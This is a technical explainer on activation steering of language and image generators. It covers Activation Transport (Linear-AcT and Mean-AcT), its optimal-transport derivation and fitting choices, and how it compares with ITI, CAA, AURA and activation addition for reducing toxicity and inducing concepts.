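# Steering language and image generators by transporting their activations

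## What activation steering is, and what optimal transport adds

Activation steering controls a generative model by changing some of its activations while it runs. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a language model or image generator computes from an input before it produces any text or picture. The model computes them using weights that were set during training, and steering leaves those weights unchanged. Editing the activations can make text less toxic, for example, or make a picture look more like a watercolour.

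Fine-tuning and prompting are more familiar ways to change what a model does. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on new examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small addition, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. With prompting, the user writes different instructions and the weights stay the same. Steering, like fine-tuning, needs access to the inside of the model, but a few hundred example sentences are often enough to set it up, and the user can turn it up, down or off between answers.

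Most early steering methods add a constant to each activation. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues at Apple (2024) argue that a constant can push activations into ranges that were rare in training. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), instead uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

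### One activation, two distributions

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small feedforward network processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's running vector, called the residual stream, whose final state determines the probabilities for the next token. An activation is one coordinate of one of these vectors, a single number at a fixed place in the network that takes a new value for each token.

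Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it over several steps. At each step, a denoising network takes in the current noisy picture and a representation of the prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the network is a UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture and then enlarges it again. In FLUX, a newer generator, it is a transformer. The layers of a UNet produce a vector for each position in the picture, as a language model's layers do for each token. In both cases, an activation is a single coordinate of one of these vectors.

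Sentences differ in length, so steering methods usually reduce an activation's values across a sentence to one number. Some use the value at the last token, and others use the highest value. Rodríguez and colleagues use the average over tokens or, for images, over positions.

Suppose we want to steer a model away from toxicity. We run a few hundred toxic sentences, the source set, through the model and record one activation's average value on each sentence, which gives a list A = (a₁, …, aₙ). We do the same with non-toxic sentences, the target set, to get B = (b₁, …, bₙ). Each list is a sample from a distribution, with means m_a and m_b and standard deviations σ_a and σ_b. To steer this activation, we need a rule that takes a value that looks like it came from A and replaces it with one that looks like it came from B.

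The same question arises for every activation one wants to change. In Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, Rodríguez and colleagues worked at 52 normalisation layers with 2,304 activations each, which makes 119,808 pairs of distributions. The source and target sets can be about anything one can collect examples of. To induce a concept in text, they used 700 sentences containing the concept as the target set and 700 about other things as the source set. For picture styles, they used 2,048 image captions as the source set and the same captions with style words added as the target set.

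The two distributions usually overlap. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The classifier on the best head was 83.3% accurate, but a plot of that head's activations along the two most informative directions still showed heavy overlap between true and false answers. Any method that moves all activations will therefore also move many that were already in the right place.

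### Earlier methods as a scaling and a shift

Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the main steering methods of 2022 to 2024 all have the same form,

T(a) = ωa + β,

where ω scales the activation and β shifts it. What differs is how each method sets the two numbers, and on which activations it uses them.

The oldest of them, from 2022, has ω = 0. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) describes how it takes each neuron's highest response within a sentence and checks how well that number predicts whether the sentence contains a given concept. The best predictors are the "expert" neurons. To make the model write about the concept, the method replaces each expert's output with a constant β, the mean of that neuron's highest responses over sentences containing the concept. The expert's output then no longer depends on the context. Suau and colleagues also tried to suppress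 toxicity by setting the constant to zero, which helped slightly when the number of experts was small. On the model MPT-7B, silencing more than 2,000 experts made the text more toxic again and raised the perplexity, which grows as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

The 2023 methods keep ω at 1 and only add a vector β. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes activation addition, which needs just one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method runs both through the model, takes the difference between their activations at one layer, multiplies it by a coefficient c, and adds the result, β = c(a⁺ − a⁻), to the activations of a new prompt. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions with wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Turner and colleagues had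 to find c and the layer by tuning.

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues developed independently in the same year, is more selective about where it acts. It ranks the attention heads by how well their classifiers detect truth and shifts only the top K, by β = ασθ, where θ is a direction in the space of the head's output, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, and α is the strength. Li and colleagues compared two choices for θ: the direction the classifier had learned, and the difference of means, which points from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones. The difference of means scored 42.3% on a measure that counts answers both truthful and informative, against 34.8% for the classifier's direction and 30.5% for the unsteered model.

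*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) also uses the difference of means. Its examples are pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ only in the final answer letter, with one letter showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. Averaging the differences in activations over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise in a single pair. This average equals the difference of the two means, so contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds β = λ(m_b − m_a), where λ is the multiplier, at every token after the user's prompt.

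Unlike the other methods, AURA has no shift. Suau and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a gentler alternative to silencing expert neurons. They score each neuron by its AUROC, the chance that it responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random non-toxic one. A neuron that can't tell them apart has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1. AURA sets ω = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) for every neuron above 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 keeps 40% of its output and a perfect detector keeps none. There is no strength to tune. On Mistral-7B, AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72.

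| Method | Year | Scaling ω | Shift β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert neurons | 2022 | 0 | mean of the highest responses on target sentences |
| Activation addition | 2023 | 1 | c(a⁺ − a⁻), from one pair of prompts |
| ITI | 2023 | 1 | ασθ, on selected attention heads |
| CAA | 2023 | 1 | λ(m_b − m_a) |
| AURA | 2024 | 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) | 0 |

AURA changes the spread of an activation by multiplying it by a factor ω, which depends on how well the neuron detects toxicity. The result has mean ωm_a and standard deviation ωσ_a, which need not equal the target's.

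### Where a constant shift goes wrong

Suppose an activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on toxic text, and mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 on non-toxic text. A mean shift adds the difference of means, 3, to every value. A typical toxic value of 0 becomes 3, which matches the non-toxic mean. But a toxic value of 4, only two standard deviations above its mean, becomes 7. That is eight standard deviations above the non-toxic mean and three and a half above the toxic one, so the later layers receive a value that the model almost never produces on either kind of text. A toxic value of −4 becomes −1, which is still eight standard deviations below the non-toxic mean.

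Real activations differ in this way. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the standard deviations of Gemma2-2B's activations on toxic text against those on non-toxic text and found that they were often unequal. They also applied ITI to toxic activations and compared the result with the non-toxic distribution. Some activations barely moved while others moved a long way, and in many cases the shapes didn't match, because ITI only shifts a distribution and can't change its shape. For this second comparison they picked activations whose toxic and non-toxic distributions differ strongly, so it shows how bad the mismatch can get but is not good evidence of how common it is.

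The multiplier adds to the problem. The formula a + λβ doesn't specify how large λ should be, so people search for a value. Turner and colleagues report coefficients typically below 15. Li and colleagues settled on α = 15, which by their definition is a shift of fifteen standard deviations along the chosen direction. They found that the combined score for truth and informativeness rises with the strength and then falls. Panickssery and colleagues saw the quality of open-ended text degrade at larger multipliers, so they restricted the range. These results are what one would expect if the damage came from activations landing outside their usual range, but they don't prove that it does.

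*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises constant shifts for a reason unrelated to spread. It objects that CAA ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. An activation already at the target mean gets the same push as one far away from it, so the behaviour after steering depends on the starting point as well as on the setting.

Still, the plain difference of means is hard to beat. Makarov (2026), who studies more elaborate transport maps in *One Vector or Many?*, calls it a strong baseline and finds that one method meant to improve on it behaves almost exactly like it. A mismatch between distributions is a reason to expect problems, but it takes experiments to find out how much they affect the output.

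### Optimal transport in one dimension

Optimal transport goes back to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked where each bit of earth from a heap should go in a hole of the same volume to keep the total work as small as possible. Machine learning uses the same idea to compare probability distributions "by asking how mass should move" (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*). Solving the problem in many dimensions takes a lot of computation and data, but on a line it can be solved by sorting.

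Suppose we have two small samples, A = (8, 1, 3) and B = (2, 4, 0), and the cost of moving a to b is (a − b)². Sorted, the samples are (1, 3, 8) and (0, 2, 4). Matching them in order sends 1 to 0, 3 to 2 and 8 to 4. This costs 1 + 1 + 16 = 18, and no other matching has a lower total cost.

The reason is short enough to give in full. Take two source values a₁ < a₂ and two target values b₁ < b₂, and suppose that some matching crosses them, sending a₁ to b₂ and a₂ to b₁. Uncrossing the pair changes nothing else in the matching, and it lowers the cost by

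(a₁ − b₂)² + (a₂ − b₁)² − (a₁ − b₁)² − (a₂ − b₂)² = 2(a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁),

which is positive. So any matching with a crossing can be improved, and the only one without crossings is the match by rank. The squared cost is not special here. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the general condition: the same solution holds for any cost that is a strictly convex function of the difference a − b.

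A matching between two finite lists says nothing yet about a new activation that was in neither list. For that one needs a function. Let F(a) be the share of source values that are at most a, and let Q(u) be the quantile function of the target, which returns the value that a share u of the target does not exceed. Matching by rank then becomes

T(a) = Q(F(a)).

An activation at the 90th percentile among toxic sentences goes to the 90th percentile among non-toxic ones. The order of the values stays the same, and the moved values have exactly the target distribution, whatever its shape. (This last part needs a source without atoms. If an activation were exactly zero on half of all toxic sentences, a function could send that half to only one place, although the target might be spread out.)

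The cost of the best matching also measures how far apart two distributions are, and this measure is the Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives it as

W_p(A, B) = ( (1/n) Σᵢ |a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎|ᵖ )^(1/p),

where a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values and p is usually 1 or 2. In the small example above W₁ = (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, which means that the values have to travel 2 units on average, and W₂ = √(18/3) ≈ 2.45. For continuous distributions the sum becomes an integral over the gap between the two quantile functions. The distance is zero only if the distributions coincide.

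If both distributions are Gaussian, the formula simplifies a great deal. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, F(a) = Φ((a − m_a)/σ_a) and Q(u) = m_b + σ_b Φ⁻¹(u). Putting one into the other cancels Φ and leaves

T(a) = m_b + (σ_b/σ_a)(a − m_a).

This is again ωa + β, with ω = σ_b/σ_a and β = m_b − ωm_a. The map moves an activation k standard deviations from the source mean to k standard deviations from the target mean. In the earlier example ω = 0.25 and β = 3, so the toxic value of 4 stays at 4 and −4 goes to 2. Both end up two standard deviations from the non-toxic mean, whereas the shift left them eight away.

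When σ_a = σ_b, the scaling ω is 1 and the formula becomes T(a) = a + m_b − m_a, the mean shift. CAA is therefore an optimal transport map too, for the case of two Gaussians with equal spreads, and so is the version of ITI that uses the difference of means, up to the choice of strength. Rodríguez and colleagues call the map with ω = 1 Mean-AcT and use it to stand for this whole family. What it leaves undone is easy to state. Between two Gaussians

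W₂² = (m_a − m_b)² + (σ_a − σ_b)²,

and a mean shift removes the first term and does not touch the second. In the example it brings the distance down from about 3.35 to 1.5. So the argument for scaling is only as strong as the difference in spread, and where σ_a and σ_b are close there is little left to gain.

Real activations are not exactly Gaussian. The full map Q(F(a)) would handle this too, but it would require estimating and storing two functions for each of perhaps a hundred thousand activations, from a few hundred examples. Rodríguez and colleagues instead use Linear-AcT, an affine map whose ω and β they fit to the sorted values by least squares. They justify this choice by observing that most activation distributions had a single peak and differed mainly in position and width. A distribution with two peaks would need a curved map. They also treat each activation separately, so their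 maps can match each distribution and still get the relations between activations wrong.

A transport map also specifies where each activation should end up, so the strength λ has a meaning that the multipliers in older methods lack. At λ = 0 the activation is unchanged, at λ = 1 it moves all the way to its target, and there is no theoretical reason to use a larger λ.

### Perplexity, MMLU and CLIP similarity

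Experiments on steering also measure what the model can still do, because a model steered into producing only gibberish would pass a toxicity test.

Perplexity is the usual first check. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it. Take the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiate it:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ).

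A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Rodríguez and colleagues measure the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 fixed sentences from Wikipedia to check whether steering has damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. They also use a separate model, Mistral-7B, to score the steered model's output and check whether it still reads like language. Before steering, Gemma2-2B scores 13.98 on the Wikipedia sentences and Meta's Llama3-8B scores 9.06. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, so the change from each model's own baseline is more informative. Repetitive text is also easy to predict, so a low score on generated text doesn't rule out repetition.

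MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge and problem-solving with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. Without steering, Gemma2-2B scores 53.1% and Llama3-8B scores 65.3%. A drop after steering means that the intervention has changed something it was not supposed to affect.

For images, the standard tool is CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. It turns an image or a text into a vector, and matching pairs get vectors that point in similar directions. The CLIP similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. To detect a style, Rodríguez and colleagues report the share of images that are more similar to a description that includes the style than to a neutral one. To check whether the content survived, they compute the similarity between the steered image and the original prompt,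 which was written without the style. Both measures are necessary, because an intervention that turned every image into the same blurred watercolour could score very well on the first while losing the content.

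## How a Linear-AcT map is computed and applied

Linear-AcT needs a separate scaling ω and shift β for every activation it changes, and finding them takes no gradient descent. Rodríguez and colleagues go through the chosen layers in order, with the same steps at each one:

1. Run the source and target sets, usually a few hundred inputs each, through the model.
2. Average each activation over the tokens of each input. For every activation in the layer this gives n source values and n target values.
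3. Sort both lists and pair the values by rank.
4. Find the ω and β for which ωa + β comes closest to b over all the pairs (a, b), in the sense of least squares.
5. Put the new maps in place, run the inputs again, and go on to the next layer.

Mean-AcT follows the same steps but fixes ω at 1, so at step 4 it only has to find β = m_b − m_a.

The sorting is essential. The twelfth toxic sentence is unrelated to the twelfth non-toxic one, so without sorting, the paired activations would be uncorrelated and a line fitted to them would be nearly flat. With ω close to 0, the map would send every activation to about m_b whatever the context, much as the expert-neuron method of 2022 does by design. Pairing the activations by rank instead provides a sample of the optimal map Q(F(a)) for the line to fit.

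The maps can be applied at any layer. Each block of Gemma2-2B has a normalisation layer after the attention heads and another after the feedforward network, which Llama3-8B lacks. Rodríguez and colleagues found that AcT generally worked best at normalisation layers. They offer what they call a naive explanation, that these layers have already centred and rescaled the activations, which keeps the source and target values in a reasonable range. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a later paper that uses the same maps, lists the up- and down-projection matrices of the feedforward network as where AcT acts in Llama models. But in the toxicity experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, the attention layers gave the best results on Llama3-8B.

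### Deriving ω and β

Let a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th smallest source and target values. Step 4 minimises

S(ω, β) = Σᵢ (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)².

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a. So the line always passes through the point (m_a, m_b), and the transported source values have exactly the target's mean. Now write ã₍ᵢ₎ = a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a and b̃₍ᵢ₎ = b₍ᵢ₎ − m_b for the deviations from the means. Substituting β leaves

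S(ω) = Σᵢ (b̃₍ᵢ₎ − ωã₍ᵢ₎)²,

whose derivative, −2 Σᵢ ã₍ᵢ₎(b̃₍ᵢ₎ − ωã₍ᵢ₎), is zero when

ω = Σᵢ ã₍ᵢ₎b̃₍ᵢ₎ / Σᵢ (ã₍ᵢ₎)².

The denominator contains the source deviations. The October 2024 preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has the squared target deviations there instead, which contradicts the loss stated in the same definition. The ICLR version has the correct formula.

A small example shows how much this matters. Take source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 4, 6, 8. The means are 2 and 6, and the deviations are −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. So ω = (2 + 0 + 2)/(1 + 0 + 1) = 2 and β = 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, which makes

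T(a) = 2a + 2.

It sends 1, 2, 3 to 4, 6, 8, a perfect match. A mean shift adds 4 to everything and gives 5, 6, 7, which has the right centre and half the right spread. The misprinted formula gives ω = 4/8 = 0.5 and T(a) = 0.5a + 5, so the values become 5.5, 6 and 6.5. That is worse than the mean shift, because it narrows a distribution that should have become wider. (The misprinted ω is the slope of the best line in the other direction, from target to source.)

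In this example ω is also the ratio of the two standard deviations, σ_b/σ_a, as in the formula for Gaussians. Rodríguez and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and the exact relation is easy to work out. Let r be the correlation between the two sorted lists. Then

ω = r · σ_b/σ_a.

r can't exceed 1, and it can't be negative because both lists increase. It equals 1 only if the sorted target values are a straight-line function of the sorted source values, so that the two samples have the same shape apart from position and width. In that case Linear-AcT and the Gaussian formula agree. Otherwise ω is a little smaller than the ratio of spreads, and the spread of the transported values is r times that of the target.

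For instance, let the source be 0, 1, 5 and keep the target at 4, 6, 8. Now r is about 0.94, and ω is 0.71 where the ratio of spreads is 0.76. The map gives roughly 4.6, 5.3 and 8.1. No straight line can do better, since the source has a long gap on one side and the target does not. Because ω is never negative, the map keeps the values in order, so the squared error that remains is itself a squared Wasserstein distance:

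W₂² = σ_b²(1 − r²).

Linear-AcT thus brings the source sample as close to the target sample, in Wasserstein distance, as any increasing affine map can.

Each map is computed from samples, and a few hundred inputs give only an estimate of the underlying distributions. For Gaussian data, the relative error of an estimated ratio of standard deviations is about 1/√n, which is 4% with 700 inputs on each side and 18% with 32. Errors in one layer's map also affect the next layer, because its inputs have already passed through the earlier maps. Rodríguez and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping each map simple.

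### Fitting the layers in sequence

If we skipped step 5 and fitted the maps of all layers at once, on activations from the unsteered model, no map would account for the changes made by the maps before it. For example, we can add a second layer to the example above that passes on its input unchanged. During fitting, both layers have source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 4, 6, 8, so both get the map 2a + 2. In use, the first map correctly turns 1 into 4, but the second then turns 4 into 10, although the target is still 4.

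Sequential fitting is meant to prevent this. With the first map applied, the source values at the second layer are 4, 6, 8. If the target values are still 4, 6, 8, the second map is T(a) = a, which leaves the values unchanged.

But this depends on leaving the target inputs unsteered, and in the formal definition by Rodríguez and colleagues, they go through the earlier maps too. In the example, the target values then reach the second layer as 10, 14, 18. The best map from 4, 6, 8 to 10, 14, 18 is again 2a + 2, so the steered values end up at 10, 14, 18, as with simultaneous fitting. For Mean-AcT, sequential and simultaneous fitting also give the same result whenever the part of the network between the two layers is linear, because the first map then shifts both lists by the same amount and leaves the difference between their means unchanged. Sequential fitting can then give a different result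 only because of the nonlinear parts of the network.

The definition has some justification, because a steered model applies its maps to every input, including those that needed no correction, and the definition uses the target activations that this model would produce. But the target set is meant to show what activations look like when nothing needs correcting, and it no longer does this if its activations shift along with the source activations.

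The other descriptions of the method don't settle which version produced the published results. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes AcT as using each finished map to recompute "all activation distributions" for the next layer, which agrees with the definition. LinEAS, the jointly trained method the paper proposes in place of AcT, runs the target inputs through the untouched network. The AcT code by Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues has settings for simultaneous and sequential fitting. Its documentation recommends sequential fitting for better performance but doesn't mention how that setting treats the target inputs. It may help to try both versions when reimplementing AcT from the paper.

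Rodríguez and colleagues compared sequential with simultaneous fitting on Gemma2-2B. They gave the model prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and measured the share of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic, which was 4.08% without steering. They again measured perplexity on the Wikipedia sentences, where it was 13.98 without steering.

| Layers | Map | Toxicity, simultaneous | Toxicity, sequential | Perplexity, simultaneous | Perplexity, sequential |
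|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Mean-AcT | 1.12% | 1.06% | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Attention | Linear-AcT | 0.97% | 0.90% | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Normalisation | Mean-AcT | 0.62% | 0.54% | 14.11 | 14.21 |
| Normalisation | Linear-AcT | 0.65% | 0.56% | 14.54 | 14.79 |

Sequential fitting gives lower toxicity than simultaneous fitting in every row, but the difference is less than one continuation in a thousand, and the standard deviations across runs are mostly several times larger. The last row also compares different strengths, 0.9 for simultaneous fitting and 1 for sequential. With a language model as the judge of toxicity, the gains were somewhat bigger, between 0.26 and 0.69 percentage points. On Llama3-8B, the classifier's measure hardly differed, and for Linear-AcT the judge's toxicity score was slightly higher after sequential fitting.

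The perplexities are harder to reconcile with the argument for sequential fitting. If its main benefit were to stop later layers from overshooting, it should disturb the model less, but perplexity rose in all four rows and in both comparisons on Llama3-8B. Sequential fitting seems to have steered a little more strongly, with slightly higher perplexity. It's a reasonable default, but fitting each map without accounting for the earlier ones would not have given very different results.

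### Strength between 0 and 1

To apply a map partially, Rodríguez and colleagues mix the old value with the new one:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

This is the standard way to interpolate between two distributions in optimal transport and goes back to Robert McCann in 1997. The interpolated map is also affine, with scaling 1 + λ(ω − 1) and shift λβ. For the map 2a + 2 and λ = 0.5, it is 1.5a + 1, so 1, 2 and 3 become 2.5, 4 and 5.5, each halfway to its destination. The average distance to the target, W₁, falls from 4 to 2. When the map matches the target exactly, steering with strength λ reduces W₁ by a fraction λ.

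In a method that adds λβ to the activation, λ is the fraction of the way to the target only if β is the full distance. Inference-time intervention uses a direction multiplied by a standard deviation as β, so λ = 1 has no special meaning there. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the best λ for reducing toxicity with this method was 8 on Gemma2-2B and 3 on Llama3-8B. When β is a difference of means, adding λβ is the same as interpolating, since (1 − λ)a + λ(a + β) = a + λβ, and λ = 1 moves the mean of the activations to the target mean.

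In an experiment with seven concepts on Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT made a concept appear most often at a strength λ of about 1, Mean-AcT at about 2.5, and inference-time intervention at about 5. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that Mean-AcT is the poorer approximation to optimal transport. They may be right, but optimal transport theory concerns the distribution of activations and doesn't imply that a concept appears most often when the activations reach the target. Mean-AcT at λ = 1 also moves every mean activation to its target value, yet the concept appeared more often at higher strengths. The toxicity experiments are weaker evidence for λ = 1, because Rodríguez and colleagues only considered strengths that raised the Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. Linear-AcT at λ = 1 already raised it by 0.81 on Gemma2-2B, which left little room for higher strengths.

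When λ exceeds 1, a mean shift keeps moving activations past the target, while Linear-AcT also keeps changing their scaling, 1 + λ(ω − 1). If ω is below 1, this scaling eventually becomes negative as λ increases. For an activation with ω = 0.25, the scaling is zero at λ = 1.33, so every value maps to the same point, and −0.5 at λ = 2, which reverses the order of the values. This may partly explain why, in the concept experiment, text quality fell quickly for Linear-AcT beyond λ = 1 and the concept became rarer.

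Equal steps in λ between 0 and 1 may not give equal steps in the output, because the later layers are nonlinear and a behaviour may switch on suddenly. Also, step 5 puts each map in place at full strength, so at λ = 0.5 the later layers receive activations that differ from the ones their maps were fitted to.

### Values outside the observed range

The fit is based only on values between the smallest and largest in the source sample, A. Rodríguez and colleagues expect the map to be least accurate in the tails, where there are few samples, so they define a transport support, the range of values that the map may change. By default, it is [min A, max A] when they remove a concept and the whole real line when they induce one. They consider the limit important when the source is narrower than the target, because ω is then above 1 and the map moves outlying values the furthest.

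In the worked example, the support is [1, 3]. Without the limit, the map would move a new activation from 5 to 12, well beyond any target value. The limit leaves it at 5, which happens to lie inside the target's range.

The limit, however, makes the map jump at both edges. At the upper edge, a value of 3 becomes 8 while 3.01 stays unchanged, so two nearly equal activations end up almost 5 apart and in reverse order. The jump at the lower edge is 3. Lowering the strength shrinks the jumps proportionally, so the upper one is 2.5 at λ = 0.5, but they vanish only at λ = 0 or where the map leaves the edge in place. Optimal transport on a line never reverses the order of two values, so the bounded map loses one of the properties that motivated it. Giving every value beyond an edge the same displacement as the edge itself would remove the jump, turning 5 into 10, but would be less cautious.

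To choose the width, Rodríguez and colleagues tried nine supports on Gemma2-2B, again for toxicity. The narrowest ran from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the source sample, the widest bounded support ran from the minimum to the maximum, and the last had no limits. Wider supports removed more toxicity but raised perplexity more. For Linear-AcT, the range from minimum to maximum removed the most toxicity among the supports that raised perplexity by less than 1, and removing the limits raised perplexity further. The default therefore depends on the cutoff chosen for perplexity and on results from one task on one model.

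The range from minimum to maximum also depends on the number of examples. With 32 Gaussian values it reaches about two standard deviations on either side of the mean, and with 700 a little over three. Collecting more data makes the map more accurate but also widens the range in which it acts. Setting the range by a fixed pair of percentiles would avoid this problem.

### Averaging over tokens

Rodríguez and colleagues compared averaging over tokens with three other ways of getting one number per input, using Linear-AcT at full strength on Gemma2-2B.

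| Value used for fitting | Toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 4.17% | 53.06% |
| Minimum over tokens | 0.77% | 45.85% |
| Maximum over tokens | 1.80% | 47.01% |
| Last token | 0.47% | 48.49% |
| Average over tokens | 0.70% | 51.87% |

Using the last token gives the lowest toxicity but lowers the MMLU score by more than 4 points, compared with 1.2 for the average. The minimum and the maximum lower MMLU even more and reduce toxicity no better than the average does. This is probably because a map fitted on each sentence's highest or lowest value describes how extremes should move, but the model applies it to every token, and most tokens aren't extreme.

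The average has a milder form of the same problem. The fit uses averages, but the map acts on single tokens, which vary more. The gap grows as the tokens of a sentence resemble each other less. In the extreme case where they are independent, the average over 25 tokens has a fifth of the standard deviation of one token. Several hundred such averages would span about three of their own standard deviations on each side of the mean, or 0.6 standard deviations of a single token. A support fitted on these averages would contain only about 45% of the tokens, and the map would leave the rest unchanged.

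Differences in sentence length can also distort the scaling. Suppose that an activation has the same token-level distribution in toxic and non-toxic text, but the toxic sentences have 10 tokens and the non-toxic ones 40. If the tokens are independent, the toxic averages have twice the spread of the non-toxic ones, so the fit gives ω = 0.5. The map would then halve every token's distance from the mean, even though the texts differ only in sentence length. Tokens in real sentences are correlated, which weakens both effects, and choosing source and target sentences of similar length would remove most of the length effect. Mean-AcT avoids the problem almost entirely, because averaging doesn't change the mean (apart from giving short sentences the same weight as long ones).

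None of the four rows in the table tests this properly. Fitting on the last token does use single-token values, but the end of a sentence is a special position, often a full stop. A fit on the values of all tokens would be more informative, but Rodríguez and colleagues don't report one. The average is the best of four options on one model, and they don't measure how far its ω is from the right ω for single tokens.

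### One peak, and one activation at a time

An affine map can shift and stretch a distribution, but it can't split one peak into two. Suppose the source values are 4, 5, 5, 6 and the target values are 0, 0, 10, 10, as might happen if the target set mixes two kinds of text. The least-squares map, T(a) = 5a − 20, sends the source values to 0, 5, 5, 10. Their mean matches the target's, but half of them land at 5, where the target has no values.

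Rodríguez and colleagues saw mostly single-peaked distributions. In each of five layers of Gemma2-2B, they plotted the transported distribution for the activation with the highest remaining cost. Even for these activations, the transported toxic values overlapped well with the non-toxic ones. This is good evidence that a straight line is enough for sentence averages. It is weaker evidence for single tokens, because averaging tends to smooth a distribution into one peak. An activation that is near zero on most words and large on a few has two separate groups of token values, but its sentence averages can still look like a bell curve.

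The remaining simplification is that Linear-AcT computes each activation's map independently of the others. For example, two activations might always be equal in the source set, with joint values (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and always opposite in the target set, with joint values (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each activation on its own takes the values −1 and 1 in both sets, so Linear-AcT leaves both activations unchanged, even though the two sets have no point in common.

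For Gaussian vectors there is a formula that takes the correlations into account. As *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) gives it, the optimal map between two Gaussians with means m₁, m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁, Σ₂ is

T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), with A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

If the covariance matrices are equal, A is the identity and a mean shift is optimal. If both are diagonal, meaning the activations are independent, A is diagonal with entries σ_b/σ_a, and the map is the Gaussian version of Linear-AcT.

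The activations don't need to be independent, though. If Σ₂ = DΣ₁D for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries, the source and target have the same correlations and differ only in their spreads. Then A = D, and separate maps for the activations are optimal, however strong the correlations are. Scaling and shifting each activation on its own can't change a correlation as long as every ω is positive, so the maps are wrong only to the extent that the correlations differ between the source and target sets.

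The full matrix A would be much harder to estimate. For one layer of 2,304 activations, it has about 5.3 million entries, whereas Linear-AcT uses 4,608 numbers. The covariance matrix estimated from 700 examples also has a rank of at most 699, so Σ₁^(−1/2) doesn't exist without some further assumption. Rodríguez and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation of the method, but they don't measure how much the correlations differ between toxic and non-toxic text.

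## What the maps did to generated text

In 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues tested AcT on three text tasks: reducing toxicity, making a model write about a chosen concept, and making its answers more truthful. They used two small models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, and compared AcT with activation addition, AURA and ITI. Their ITI baseline takes its direction from a classifier. Li and colleagues had found this variant weaker than the one that uses the difference of means, which Mean-AcT represents here.

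### Toxicity

For the first task, Rodríguez and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead language models to write toxic text, and repeated the test five times. The score is again the share of continuations that a classifier flags as toxic. For each method, they report the type of layer that worked best and the strength that removed the most toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 1.

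| Method | Toxicity, Gemma2-2B | Perplexity | MMLU | Toxicity, Llama3-8B | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Activation addition | 3.96% | +0.72 | −0.1 | 5.57% | +0.65 | +0.2 |
| AURA | 2.12% | +0.21 | −0.1 | 1.90% | +0.45 | +0.2 |
| ITI | 0.74% | +0.92 | −0.5 | 1.60% | +0.42 | −0.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | +0.23 | −1.5 | 1.38% | +0.49 | −0.7 |
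| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | +0.81 | −1.8 | 1.35% | +0.49 | −0.8 |

Linear-AcT cut toxic continuations on Gemma2-2B from about 42 in 1,000 to about 6, a factor of 7.5, and cut toxicity on Llama3-8B by a factor of 4.3. ITI came close on both models, with a gap of about two continuations in 1,000, roughly the standard deviation between runs. Activation addition barely changed toxicity. AURA reduced toxicity less than Linear-AcT but hardly affected MMLU scores, whereas Linear-AcT lost 1.8 points on Gemma2-2B, the most of any method.

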